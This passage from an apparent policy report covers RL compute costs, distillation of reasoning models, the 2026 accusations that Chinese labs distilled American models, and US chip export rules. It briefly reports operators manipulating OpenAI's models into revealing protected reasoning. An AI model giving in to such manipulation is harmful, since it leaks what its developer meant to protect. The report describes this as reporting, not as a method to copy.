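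DeepSeek's first GRPO experiment was also small. DeepSeek trained a model with 7 billion weights on about 144,000 questions, with 64 attempts at each and at most 1,024 tokens per attempt. One pass through the questions took at most 4 × 10²⁰ FLOP, by Epoch AI's rule of 6 FLOP per weight per token. On H800s running at 10% of peak speed, that is about 1,100 GPU-hours, or $2,200 at $2 an hour. A national chip shortage hardly forces anyone to economise on an experiment of that size, although the researchers may have been thinking ahead to larger ones.

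### What the same laboratories would have done with more chips

Nobody can observe what DeepSeek would have done with unlimited chips, but R1-Zero's training compute gives a rough idea of how much pressure it was under. If the value model that GRPO omits would have added a fifth to R1-Zero's 101,000 GPU-hours, GRPO saved DeepSeek about 20,000 GPU-hours, or $40,000. Pretraining the base model cost more than a hundred times as much, so a company desperate for chips would have had far more to gain by economising there, as DeepSeek did. GRPO was worth more than $40,000 because it also saved memory and because DeepSeek did many trial runs before the final one, but it still looks more like a convenient engineering choice than a necessity.

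The incentive to save also grows with the size of the budget. A method that cuts RL costs by a sixth saves about $170,000 on a $1 million run and about $170 million on a $1 billion run, so the company with the most chips has the most money to gain from better algorithms. If scarcity produces better algorithms, it must do so by changing what engineers work on. A rich company can get a higher score by buying more chips, so its best engineers may work on scaling up, while engineers at a company that can't buy more have to work on efficiency. That is plausible, but it would be hard to detect from published papers.

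Scarcity can also make efficient methods harder to find. Khatri and colleagues used more than 400,000 GPU-hours to learn which RL choices still work at scale, four times the hours of DeepSeek's final R1-Zero run and on faster chips. If controls kept Chinese laboratories from running experiments of this kind, they may have prevented some discoveries as well as encouraged others.

Brookings weakens its own argument by noting that China has a strong black market in restricted chips and that Chinese companies can rent computing power abroad. The easier the controls are to evade, the less they can explain about how Chinese companies work.

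### What laboratories without restrictions did

Laboratories outside China use and invent similar methods. Mistral released Magistral in June 2025, the same month as MiniMax-M1, using a training recipe close to DAPO. DAPO was already public, so Magistral is better evidence that good methods spread than that Mistral would have invented this one independently.

The American software company ServiceNow is a better test. Its method, PipelineRL, which ScaleRL uses, generates attempts and trains continuously, sending new weights to the generating GPUs as soon as they are ready. This cuts idle time and keeps the attempts closer to the current model. Khatri and colleagues count this choice among the three that matter most, along with the loss function and number precision. ServiceNow, which had no chip controls to work around, therefore produced one of the largest efficiency gains in their study,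 while MiniMax contributed the other two.

Mistral and ServiceNow have far fewer chips than OpenAI or Google, so a defender of the scarcity argument could say that they were short of compute too. But scarcity would then be normal for smaller companies rather than an effect of export controls.

Testing whether scarcity produced these algorithms would require a comparison with the richest laboratories, but they don't publish their methods. OpenAI may have found something like GRPO or CISPO before the Chinese laboratories did, or something better, or it may have used more compute and not needed them. The number of published papers depends as much on companies' willingness to publish as on their inventiveness. Each Chinese paper also made the next one easier to write, with or without a shortage of chips. MiniMax, for example, took its group scoring from GRPO and its resampling and length penalty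 from DAPO.

Better evidence would come from inside the companies, such as records showing that a team chose a method because it couldn't get chips. If a rule change gave Chinese laboratories more chips, and their efficiency improvements then slowed while other laboratories' continued at the same pace, that would also support the scarcity argument.

### Published methods are available to everyone

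Even if scarcity did produce these algorithms, Chinese laboratories gave most of the advantage away by publishing them. ScaleRL shows how quickly this can happen. Khatri and colleagues, most of whom did the work at Meta, invented none of its main parts:

| Part of ScaleRL | Published source |
|---|---|
| CISPO loss function | MiniMax |
| More precise last layer | MiniMax |
| Continuous generation and training | ServiceNow |
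| Averaging the update within each problem | ByteDance and Tsinghua |
| Dropping problems with identical scores | ByteDance |
| Ending long attempts with a phrase such as "time is up" | Zhipu, Alibaba |
| Retiring problems the model nearly always solves | Polaris, the project behind the training problems |

Most parts of the combined method came from Chinese laboratories. Within months of MiniMax's paper, researchers at an American company were running it for 100,000 GPU-hours on newer chips than DeepSeek or MiniMax had used.

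A better recipe helps a laboratory with fewer chips only until better-supplied rivals adopt it. Improvements that raise the ceiling may even help the larger company more, because a developer with enough compute to get close to the ceiling gains more from raising it from 0.52 to 0.61 than one that runs out of chips halfway up the curve.

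## Can a follower train on a leader's reasoning traces instead of running its own reinforcement learning?

Better algorithms reduce the compute a follower needs for its own trial and error. A follower can also skip much of that trial and error through distillation, which Toner (2026), in testimony to the US Senate Judiciary Committee, described as prompting one model to generate outputs that can serve as training data for another. The stronger model is the teacher, and the model in training is the student. Developers routinely distil their own large models into smaller, cheaper ones. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic accused Chinese companies of distilling American models without permission.

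### How distillation works

To distil a reasoning model, a developer gives this teacher model a large set of problems with known answers and records its full reasoning on each. A program discards the traces that end in a wrong answer. The developer trains a student model on the rest by supervised fine-tuning, and the student does not generate its own attempts.

Suppose a student model solves a problem 2% of the time and each attempt takes 10,000 tokens. In RL, it has to write about 500,000 tokens to find one correct solution, while a teacher's trace gives it one in 10,000 tokens. By Epoch AI's rule of 6 FLOP per weight per token, learning from the trace takes about 50 times less compute, and the gap in GPU-hours is even larger.

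Training on a better teacher's traces corrects the student at every token, while RL gives one reward per attempt, but this is probably only part of the advantage. The traces also include steps the student would rarely take. The student's own correct solutions consist of steps it was already likely to take, and training on them works less well than RL.

A developer that trains on a leader's reasoning traces benefits from the compute the leader used to find reasoning that works. DeepSeek released R1 under a licence that lets anyone use it, so other developers can train on its traces without repeating DeepSeek's 147,000 GPU-hours.

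### The same model trained both ways

DeepSeek compared the two methods on Alibaba's Qwen2.5-32B. It trained one copy by RL for more than 10,000 steps on mathematics, code and science problems. It trained another on traces from R1, using about 800,000 samples. *DeepSeek-R1* gives these scores:

| Test | Own RL | Distilled from R1 | R1 itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 47.0% | 72.6% | 79.8% |
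| MATH-500 | 91.6% | 94.3% | 97.3% |
| GPQA Diamond | 55.0% | 62.1% | 71.5% |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 40.2% | 57.2% | 65.9% |

Distillation did better on every test and closed more than three-quarters of the gap to R1 on AIME. It closed less than half of the gap on GPQA Diamond, perhaps because those questions need scientific knowledge that a smaller model lacks. The survey *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) also notes that DeepSeek's distilled models beat the small models it tried to train directly by RL.

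The copy trained with RL may have done badly because DeepSeek's recipe didn't suit it. But DAPO, a later RL method, reached only 50% on AIME with the same base model.

DeepSeek didn't publish the compute for this comparison, so these figures are rough estimates. If the traces averaged 5,000 tokens, one pass through 800,000 of them would take about 700 H800 GPU-hours, or $1,400 at $2 an hour. If the RL copy made 512 attempts per step, as R1-Zero did, and they averaged the same length, it would have needed about 14,000 GPU-hours. That is roughly 20 times as much as the distilled copy, or 6 times if the distilled copy went through its data three times. Neither estimate includes the compute used to train R1 or generate the traces.

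The student's pretraining still matters. DeepSeek distilled R1 into Qwen models of four sizes, which scored on AIME 29% (1.5 billion weights), 56% (7 billion), 70% (14 billion) and 73% (32 billion).

### How few traces can be enough

Some early projects used far less data. In *s1* (2025), Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues fine-tuned the chat version of Qwen2.5-32B on only 1,000 questions with reasoning traces from a Google Gemini model. Training took 26 minutes on 16 H100 chips, about 7 GPU-hours. The model's AIME 2024 score rose from 27% to 50%, and to 57% when the researchers made it continue reasoning past the point where it would have stopped. A thousand examples can't teach much mathematics, so the traces mostly taught the model to use what it had learned in pretraining.

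Chinese researchers were doing similar work before R1 came out. According to *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times, a team at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 in November 2024. The team turned them into 10,750 training examples in two languages and used them to train Qwen2.5-72B. They also warned that relying too heavily on distillation could leave developers dependent on other companies' breakthroughs.

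### Letting the teacher mark the student's own attempts

A student that only reads good solutions never practises recovering from its own mistakes. On-policy distillation addresses this by having the student write the attempt while the teacher judges every token of it. Training reduces the following sum over the tokens of the attempt:

D = Σ log(q / p)

Here q and p are the probabilities that the student and the teacher, respectively, give to the same token. If both give 60%, the token adds nothing to the loss. If the student gives 60% and the teacher 1%, it adds log 60, or about 4.1, and training pushes the student away from that choice. The student gets a correction at every token, as in ordinary distillation, but on the text it tends to write.

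Alibaba's *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) compares on-policy distillation with RL. Alibaba first trained a model with 8 billion weights on written traces, then continued training it separately with each method. The teacher for on-policy distillation had 32 billion weights.

| Training | AIME 2024 | GPQA Diamond | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written traces only | 55.0% | 55.6% | Not reported |
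| Traces, then RL | 67.6% | 61.3% | 17,920 |
| Traces, then on-policy distillation | 74.4% | 63.3% | 1,800 |

On-policy distillation scored higher with a tenth of the compute, although Alibaba had to train the teacher first. The method also needs the teacher's probabilities for text the student wrote. A developer can compute them for any model whose weights it holds, but companies that sell access to closed models don't normally provide them. A follower can therefore use on-policy distillation with its own larger model or an openly released one, while anyone copying OpenAI's or Anthropic's best models has to train on their written answers.

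### What distillation leaves out

The leading American companies hide most of their models' reasoning, so a customer sees only the final answer and perhaps a summary. A student model trained on a 500-token answer learns little about the 20,000 tokens of reasoning behind it, including the wrong turns and the checks that exposed them. A follower can ask a model to explain its answer afterwards, but the explanation will probably be tidier than the original reasoning.

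A distilled model can also be weaker than its benchmark scores suggest. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023), Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues trained open models on ChatGPT's answers. Human raters judged the models' answers nearly as good as ChatGPT's, but targeted tests showed that the models had copied its style and closed little of the gap in ability, except on tasks that the training data covered well. Those models learned from short chat answers rather than reasoning traces, so the finding may underestimate models distilled from R1. It still matches Epoch AI's observation that small distilled models tend to do better on benchmarks than in other work.

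A student model can surpass its teacher if it does its own RL after distillation. Nvidia fine-tuned Llama-Nemotron Ultra partly on R1's traces, which brought it most of the way to R1 with little compute, though it still trailed on GPQA Diamond. RL then took it past R1 on that benchmark, but used nearly as many GPU-hours as DeepSeek's whole R1 effort. DeepSeek also concluded from its own comparison that progress beyond existing models may still need stronger base models and more RL.

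Followers therefore often combine a leader's traces with their own RL. Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning was trained on traces from o3-mini and then given a very small RL run. Cai and colleagues repeatedly alternated between training on a few of a stronger model's solutions and RL. Patel and AJ (2025) report in *Scaling Reinforcement Learning* that Alibaba used fewer than 4,000 question-answer pairs in one RL stage for Qwen3. Each question had to be hard, within the model's ability and absent from the earlier fine-tuning data. Finding such questions takes a lot of generation and filtering, so the small number of pairs understates the compute involved.

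A teacher can also help with the RL itself. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) alleges that Chinese laboratories used its Claude models to generate tens of thousands of RL tasks, and that DeepSeek used Claude to grade answers against written criteria. Buying 10,000 tasks would cost $2 million to $20 million at the $200 to $2,000 per task that Barber and Denain reported. Tasks written by a model would cost far less, though someone would still have to check them. The follower still needs its own chips, because its own model has to attempt the tasks.

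### The accusations of 2026

In a letter to the US House Select Committee on China on 12 February 2026, OpenAI accused DeepSeek of "ongoing efforts to free-ride" on American laboratories, according to Computer Weekly's *US artificial intelligence developers accuse Chinese firms of stealing their data*. OpenAI also wrote that Chinese companies had moved beyond collecting chains of thought and now combined generated data, large-scale cleaning and RL-like training.

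Anthropic followed on 23 February with counts for three companies, and later accused Alibaba. *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, an October 2026 report by the American think tank SCSP, collects Anthropic's counts. The rest of the table comes from Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign*.

| Accuser | Accused | Claimed scale |
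|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, February | DeepSeek | Over 150,000 exchanges |
| Anthropic, February | Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million exchanges |
| Anthropic, February | MiniMax | Over 13 million exchanges |
| Anthropic, June | Alibaba | Over 28.8 million exchanges in about six weeks |
| Anthropic, September | Moonshot AI | Nearly 300,000 customer requests in ten days |
| OpenAI, September | People associated with Moonshot AI | 16,000 attempts to extract hidden reasoning, from over 4,000 users |

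Anthropic doesn't sell Claude in China. It says the laboratories reached Claude through resellers and fraudulent accounts, with about 24,000 such accounts in the February cases and nearly 25,000 in Alibaba's. It says it identified the companies from network addresses, account data and information from other firms, and that some of Moonshot's account data matched the public profiles of senior staff. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours.

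OpenAI says in *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* (30 September) that the operators manipulated its models into revealing protected reasoning but did not break its encryption. It didn't say how often they succeeded or how many of the 4,000 users had ties to Moonshot, and it wasn't sure that all the users worked together.

In September, the NSA, CISA and FBI backed the U.S. companies with a joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). The agencies name DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai, and call distillation the core of these companies' AI development. They say Moonshot trained its Kimi K3 model on a significant amount of data from Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.

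### Replies and checks

Moonshot denied that Kimi K3's gains came from distillation and credited changes to the model's architecture, according to Lin's *US Curbs On Overseas Computing Could Delay Flagship Chinese SI Models*. China's Ministry of Commerce responded to American threats of sanctions by saying that the accusations lacked evidence and that they amounted to a double standard because many American companies had distilled Chinese models, according to CSET's translation, *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter’s Question*. The ministry also argued that Chinese models follow American ones too quickly for distillation to explain them.

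The ministry's timing argument is somewhat persuasive for a whole model but weak for its final training stages. Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5 dates from June 2026, about five weeks before Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July. That is too little time to pretrain a very large model but enough to fine-tune one on new traces.

Its counter-charge is at least partly plausible. Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026) cites a South China Morning Post claim that the American company Thinking Machines used other models, including Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, to generate early training data for its Inkling model. But Moonshot releases its weights openly, while OpenAI and Anthropic restrict the use of their models' output to train competitors.

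No outsider has verified the exchange counts, as SCSP acknowledges, and some of the traffic may not have been for training. The agencies say that MiniMax also used Anthropic's coding tool for ordinary software work, and Anthropic says that Moonshot was passing on requests from its own customers. The number of exchanges is also a poor measure of their effect. DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges are less than a fifth of the samples it used to train its own small models, but *s1* showed that 1,000 good traces can greatly change a model's score.

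Reuters independently reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company filings and other documents and found that distillation from American models had spread from research into industry. In April 2025, for example, Alibaba researchers described using GPT-4 and GPT-4o to generate and refine training data for smaller Qwen models. The documents describe the practice openly, but they don't confirm the alleged use of fraudulent accounts.

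The agencies' account of DeepSeek contains a clear error. They say DeepSeek distilled 12 American models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train V3 and R1. R1 came out in January 2025, but OpenAI didn't release GPT-5 until that August, and Anthropic didn't release Sonnet 4.5 until September. DeepSeek updated both of its models during 2025, so some of the listed models may have contributed to later versions, but GPT-5 and Sonnet 4.5 still came out after the period the agencies give.

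DeepSeek says R1 didn't learn by copying reasoning examples from OpenAI's models, according to Scientific American. It admits that some web pages in its base model's pretraining data contained many answers written by OpenAI models, but says it didn't add such data on purpose. Other laboratories, including ByteDance and Tsinghua with DAPO, have reproduced the main R1-Zero result by RL without a teacher's traces. This shows that the method can work as DeepSeek described, though it doesn't prove DeepSeek's account.

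The agencies also call DeepSeek's $5.6 million training cost misleading because it leaves out the cost of distilled data. That data would add little to the total. Ten billion tokens at an assumed price of $15 per million would cost $150,000, less than 3% of the $5.6 million. If the agencies are right, DeepSeek would have saved the much larger cost of developing the teacher model.

### What governments have done

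The Trump administration promised a crackdown in April 2026, and House Republicans proposed the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act the same month. According to The Straits Times' *US House to weigh penalties on AI model copying by Chinese firms*, the bill would have the government identify Chinese and Russian entities that improperly copy American models and consider sanctions against them. One option is to add them to the Entity List, the Commerce Department's register of foreign organisations to which American companies may not export certain goods without a licence.

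The House had passed the bill by July 2026, according to *美国加速立法应对'对抗性蒸馏'*, an article from the Chinese news site Huxiu. It had not become law by mid-November, when Hansen's *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race* (2026) was still urging Congress to pass it and the government to put the accused companies on the Entity List. In October, two House members introduced the AI Cyber Defense Act, which would direct the National Institute of Standards and Technology to define distillation attacks and write voluntary standards for preventing them, according to MeriTalk's *Bipartisan Bill Would Task NIST With AI Cyber Defense Standards*.

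American officials also raised the issue with Chinese regulators in Chengdu in July, according to Reuters. The Chinese side defended distillation as a standard technique and said it was open to acting against intellectual property theft, but made no concrete commitments. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wrote on 23 July that sanctions were "on the table". Zhou (2026), in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*, reported in mid-October that the US government had not placed any company on the Entity List over distillation.

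The companies' own defences have probably mattered more so far. Anthropic and OpenAI have tightened protection of hidden reasoning, and the American agencies advise companies to subtly alter the answers they give suspected distillers, or to switch those users to weaker models without telling them. These measures can also harm customers whom a company wrongly suspects.

### Does distillation weaken chip controls or show that they work?

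Reuters' report suggests that distillation could undercut the controls, because Chinese developers can build on their American rivals' abilities. Anthropic argues instead that people are wrong to treat Chinese progress as proof that the controls have failed, because that progress depends in significant part on capabilities taken from American models. It adds that distilling at scale itself requires advanced chips.

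The claim about chips is weak when applied to the distillation step. If each of the 28.8 million exchanges attributed to Alibaba contained 5,000 tokens and Alibaba trained a model of DeepSeek's size on all of them, one pass would take about 30,000 H800 GPU-hours, less than a third of R1-Zero's RL run. Generating the teacher's answers also takes compute, but that happens on American companies' chips. A follower needs many more chips of its own to pretrain a strong student, run RL afterwards and serve users.

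Lin quotes Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, who makes a similar distinction. Chan expects measures against distillation to affect Chinese laboratories sooner, by hindering the post-training of intermediate releases. He expects limits on remote access to chips to have a major impact on pretraining for flagship models.

Anthropic's argument is stronger if distilled models stay behind their teachers. A follower can't copy a model before its developer releases it, and Moonshot itself said Kimi K3 trailed Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol overall, according to CyberScoop. But a lag of a few months may matter little for many uses, and a follower with enough chips can reduce it through its own RL. An American official told Reuters that distillation was the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap, while two people familiar with Chinese developers said engineering, algorithms,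 data and model design mattered too.

Even heavy reliance on distillation wouldn't prove that a company was short of chips. Distillation takes so little compute that a developer with plenty of chips would use it too, as American companies do with their own models. Better evidence would come from watching what happens when a follower loses access to its teacher.

Better safeguards against distillation may have begun to slow at least one Chinese lab in late 2026. *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), a Reuters report in The Business Times, says that Z.ai missed its November target for GLM-5.5, a model with about 3 trillion weights. One unnamed person blamed the delay partly on these safeguards and said that new American restrictions on overseas computing, which took effect on 19 November, could push the release into 2027. On 23 November Z.ai released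 GLM-5.4, built on an existing model with 750 billion weights. The delay is consistent with the view that Z.ai depended on American models, but the link to safeguards rests on one anonymous account, and a model four times the size could run late for many reasons.

If the safeguards hold, followers will have to replace the missing traces with their own RL. By the rough estimate for DeepSeek's 32B model, that takes 6 to 20 times as much compute, so chip controls would hinder them more. The effect would be smaller for companies well behind the frontier, which can still distil from openly released models such as R1.

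## Which chips does reinforcement learning need?

A follower that has to run its own RL needs some chips to generate attempts and others to update the weights using the scored attempts. Generating attempts takes up most of the chips, and its speed depends more on how fast a chip reads its own memory than on how fast it calculates. The first American chip rules were based on calculating speed and the links between chips, so they targeted pretraining more than RL.

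### Why writing attempts leaves chips idle

In pretraining, a chip can process all the tokens of a text at once, because the text already exists. When a model generates text, it produces one token at a time, and for each token the chip has to read the model's weights from memory again. It also has to read the key-value cache, which stores intermediate results for every earlier token.

When a chip generates one token at a time, it spends far less time on arithmetic than on reading the model's weights from memory. Take a model that uses all of its 70 billion weights for every token and stores each in one byte. Nvidia's H100 needs about 21 milliseconds to read the weights, and in that time it could do the arithmetic for nearly 150 tokens. Generating many attempts at once lets them share one reading of the weights. But each attempt needs its own cache, and in Meta's Llama 3 model of that size,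 the cache for a 10,000-token attempt takes about 3.3 gigabytes. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so only three such attempts fit alongside the weights.

Developers do better by spreading a model over many chips. *10x more training compute 5x greater task length kind of*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, estimates the speed of a model with 2 trillion weights, 250 billion of them active per token, on 32 of Nvidia's H200 chips. Reading a chip's whole memory takes about 25 milliseconds, and each token must pass through four groups of eight chips in turn, so each attempt grows by about 10 tokens a second. Speculative decoding, in which a small model guesses several tokens ahead and the large one checks them together, raises that to 40. With 200 attempts running at once, the chips reach about 12% of their peak speed, compared with roughly 40% in pretraining.

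Somala, in *Ban the H20*, a 2025 article for the newsletter ChinaTalk, gives similar figures: about 10% when generating text and 30 to 50% in training. The table applies the ranges that Denain and Wu assume, including the lower RL range in their appendix, to 10²³ FLOP on H800s, which have a peak speed of 9.89 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second:

| Stage | At the top of the range | At the bottom of the range |
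|---|---|---|
| Pretraining (35% to 15%) | 80,000 GPU-hours | 187,000 GPU-hours |
| RL (20% to 5%) | 140,000 GPU-hours | 562,000 GPU-hours |
| RL, appendix range (10% to 1%) | 281,000 GPU-hours | 2.8 million GPU-hours |

At the middle of the ranges, RL takes twice as many GPU-hours as pretraining for the same number of FLOP, or four to five times as many using the appendix's figures. These figures are assumptions rather than measurements, and they average over generating samples and updating the model.

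### Splitting the work between machines

In an asynchronous set-up, the two jobs run on separate chips at the same time:

1. The generator chips hold a recent copy of the model and write attempts without stopping.
2. A checker scores each finished attempt. For code, this means running tests, which ordinary processors can do.
3. The attempts and their scores, along with the probability the generator gave each token, go into a queue.
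4. The trainer chips take a batch from the queue and update the weights.
5. The trainer sends the new weights to the generators, which load them and carry on, even in the middle of an attempt.

ScaleRL used 64 chips to generate attempts and 16 to train the model. The generators send very little data to the trainers. A batch of 512 attempts of 9,000 tokens each, at 8 bytes per token, comes to 37 megabytes, which a home internet connection could carry.

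Sending the updated weights back to the generators moves more data. DeepSeek's model takes up about 670 gigabytes at one byte per weight. A link of 100 gigabits a second between two cities could send that in 54 seconds. R1-Zero's steps averaged 68 seconds, so the link could keep up. At 10 gigabits a second, the transfer would take nine minutes, and the generators would be about eight updates behind. Slow links matter less when attempts are longer, because each step takes longer.

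Prime Intellect, an American start-up, has tested RL with volunteers' machines around the world writing the attempts. It released the resulting model, INTELLECT-2, in May 2025. The company trained the model, which has 32 billion weights, on about 285,000 mathematics and coding tasks, and used several times as much compute for writing attempts as for updating the weights. INTELLECT-2 scored about two points higher on AIME 2024 than QwQ-32B, the Alibaba model it started from, a gain of less than one problem. QwQ-32B was already a strong reasoning model, so the result shows that scattered generation is feasible but not that it produces large improvements.

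Prime Intellect kept the chips that update the weights close together. A large model doesn't fit on one chip, so each of these trainer chips holds part of it. They pass intermediate results back and forth for every layer, then combine their corrections before the next step, so one slow link makes them all wait. Generators have a milder version of this problem. The 32 chips in the LessWrong estimate must also sit close together, but one group of 32 never needs to exchange data with another.

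Training doesn't always need a tight cluster. Prime Intellect pretrained INTELLECT-1, a small model with 10 billion weights, on up to 14 eight-chip machines spread over three continents. Each machine worked alone for a while before they pooled their changes. But the company later ran RL for INTELLECT-3, which has 106 billion weights, on a single cluster of 512 H200s. DeepSeek and MiniMax used clusters of the same size for their RL runs.

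### The H20 and the limits of a peak-speed rule

Nvidia has twice designed a chip for China around the American limits. The October 2022 rules restricted chips that combined high calculating speed with fast links to other chips, so Nvidia slowed the links and sold the H800. A year later officials stopped considering link speed and tightened the limits on calculating speed. Nvidia then sold the H20, which calculates slowly but has excellent memory. The rules now measure peak calculating speed by total processing performance (TPP), which is trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each number.

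| Chip | Peak speed (TPP) | Link to other chips (GB/s) | Memory (GB) | Memory speed (TB/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 15,800 | 900 | 80 | 3.4 |
| H800 | 15,800 | 400 | 80 | 3.4 |
| H20 | 2,400 | 900 | 96 | 4.0 |
| H200 | 15,800 | 900 | 141 | 4.8 |

Somala argued that the United States should ban the H20 because using models, rather than pretraining them, was becoming the main source of progress. He reported that the H20 produced up to 20% more tokens per second than the H100, and cited a SemiAnalysis estimate that Nvidia had made over a million H20s in 2024. He also argued that China's computing power, much of it scattered in small clusters left over from a 2023 rush to build models, suited generation better than pretraining. Because old chips remain useful for generation much longer than for training, a late ban would take years to have an effect.

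Somala's case is strong for long attempts but weaker for RL as a whole. The H20's peak speed is 15% of the H100's, so it can't match an H100 on any job that uses more than 15% of the H100's peak, and Denain and Wu's main range for RL runs up to 20%. Somala also points out that DeepSeek's attention design cuts the cache by over 90%, which makes calculating speed matter more in short and medium-length work. His suggestion that a 30-fold advantage in efficiency could more than make up for having one-fifteenth of the hardware is less convincing, because DeepSeek published its methods and American companies can use them too.

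By a rough calculation, a limit on peak speed multiplies the number of chips needed by nearly seven in pretraining and by two or three in RL. Replacing 80 H100s with H20s in pretraining would take about 530 chips, even if the links between them caused no trouble. In RL with ScaleRL's split, 53 H20s would replace the 64 generators, on Somala's best figure, and 107 would replace the 16 trainers, for a total of 160. If the generator H20s ran at 40% of their peak while the H100s they replaced ran at 10%, the total would be about 210. The limit would hardly affect a developer who had a few good chips for the trainers.

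The United States began requiring a licence for the H20 in April 2025, then agreed that summer to grant some. Whether to allow H20 exports now matters much less, because Washington licenses the H200, which has better memory and calculates nearly seven times as fast.

### Huawei's chips

Generation is also where Chinese chips are most competitive. According to Somala, DeepSeek found that Huawei's Ascend 910C could run models at 60% of the H100's speed after engineers had tuned the software for it.

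Huawei has also used its own chips for RL. In 2025 it reported a speed of 35,000 tokens a second on a system of 384 Ascend chips while training Pangu Ultra MoE, a model with 718 billion weights. That is about 90 tokens a second per chip. R1-Zero's run works out at very roughly 75 to 90 per H800, if its attempts averaged 5,000 to 6,000 tokens. Huawei's figure is self-reported, and speed alone doesn't show how much the model improved.

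Other evidence is less encouraging for Huawei. The Financial Times reported in August 2025 that DeepSeek had tried to train R1's successor on Huawei's Ascend chips, ran into persistent technical problems, and went back to Nvidia chips for training while keeping the Ascend chips for running the model. The report didn't distinguish between pretraining and RL.

A lab could in principle generate samples on Huawei chips and train on Nvidia chips, but this would probably widen the mismatch in token probabilities between the two steps, which MiniMax had to fix even when it used Nvidia chips for both.

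### The American rules in December 2026

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) has governed direct sales since 15 January. The bureau, part of the Commerce Department, now reviews exports case by case if a chip has a TPP below 21,000 and total memory speed below 6,500 GB a second, so it no longer considers calculating speed alone. Exporters must also show that American customers won't wait longer for chips, keep shipments to China below half of what they ship to American customers, and have an independent laboratory in the United States test the chips. Chips that pass through the United States are subject to a 25% tariff, according to Republic World's *Nvidia Stops Shipping US-Approved H200 AI Chips To China*.

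| Chip | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| H20 | Below both limits, but a poor fit for the other conditions |
| H200 and AMD's MI325X | Case-by-case review |
| Blackwell, Rubin and other faster chips | Presumption of denial |

The H20 is a poor fit for the January rule, which covers only products on sale in the United States and caps exports to China at half of a product's American sales. Nvidia made the H20 for China, so its American sales, and therefore its quota, are close to zero. On a plain reading of the rule, a new application to export it would face a presumption of denial.

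A second rule covers chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026) describes the aim as stopping companies from getting around the sales limits through data centres in third countries. Since 19 November, suppliers need a licence to send covered chips to any data centre that they know will give companies based in China, or in other countries under an American arms embargo, access to more than 12 million TPP. Data centres already above that threshold have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence, according to *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (National Law Review, 2026). Sales to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now generally need a licence too, unless the buyer is American. The rule also covers remote computing that someone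 else uses to train models for Chinese companies, according to *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (Jones Day, 2026).

Twelve million TPP is about 750 H100s or H200s, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). That is very little computing power for pretraining a leading model, but not for RL. The 512 H800s that DeepSeek used for R1-Zero's RL run total about 8 million TPP, so a Chinese company could rent enough computing power abroad to repeat the whole run without anyone needing a licence.

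Because RL is easy to split across sites, a company could also try to rent 700 chips in each of ten places. The bureau anticipated this by treating "linked data centers" that share workloads as one data center. This rule is harder to enforce than a chip count, because the operator of one site sees only a customer generating text, which looks the same whether the text goes to users or to a training system elsewhere.

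The threshold also doesn't account for memory. About 750 H200s or 5,000 H20s would reach it, but the H20s together would read from memory more than five times as fast. The H20s might not count toward it, because Nvidia designed them to fall outside the chip category that the rule covers. Few H20s are for rent outside China, so this gap matters mainly for future chips with the same balance of computing power and memory speed.

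### How many chips have arrived

The US has approved far more chips for China than have been delivered. Washington approved nearly 900,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese companies between December 2025 and May 2026, according to House Foreign Affairs Committee licensing data described in Reuters' *How China got access to Nvidia's AI chips*. Yet AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026) reported that Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the bureau, told Congress on 14 July that H200 exports to China had been "minimal".

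Much of the delay comes from Beijing, which wants to depend less on American technology. China issues its own import licences one at a time, and *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reported that companies must keep most of their allowance, up to 100,000 chips each, outside the mainland. By early November, several large internet companies had each received about 10,000 H200s, while about 600,000 sat in Hong Kong, according to unnamed people cited in CNA's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*.

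Nvidia's accounts don't obviously support the larger number. The company sold China $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper chips, the generation that includes the H200, in the quarter that ended on 25 October. An eight-chip H200 server cost about $300,000 on China's unofficial market a year earlier, or $37,500 per chip. At that price, $2.4 billion buys about 64,000 chips, and 600,000 would cost over $22 billion. Nvidia may not yet have counted most of the stockpile as sold, or the stockpile may be smaller than reported.

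On 17 November, Nvidia said without giving a reason that it was no longer shipping licensed Hopper chips to China, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval*. Chinese companies have turned to weaker products that the rules allow, and ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent have ordered more than 3 million of Nvidia's RTX Pro 5500 graphics cards, CNA reports.

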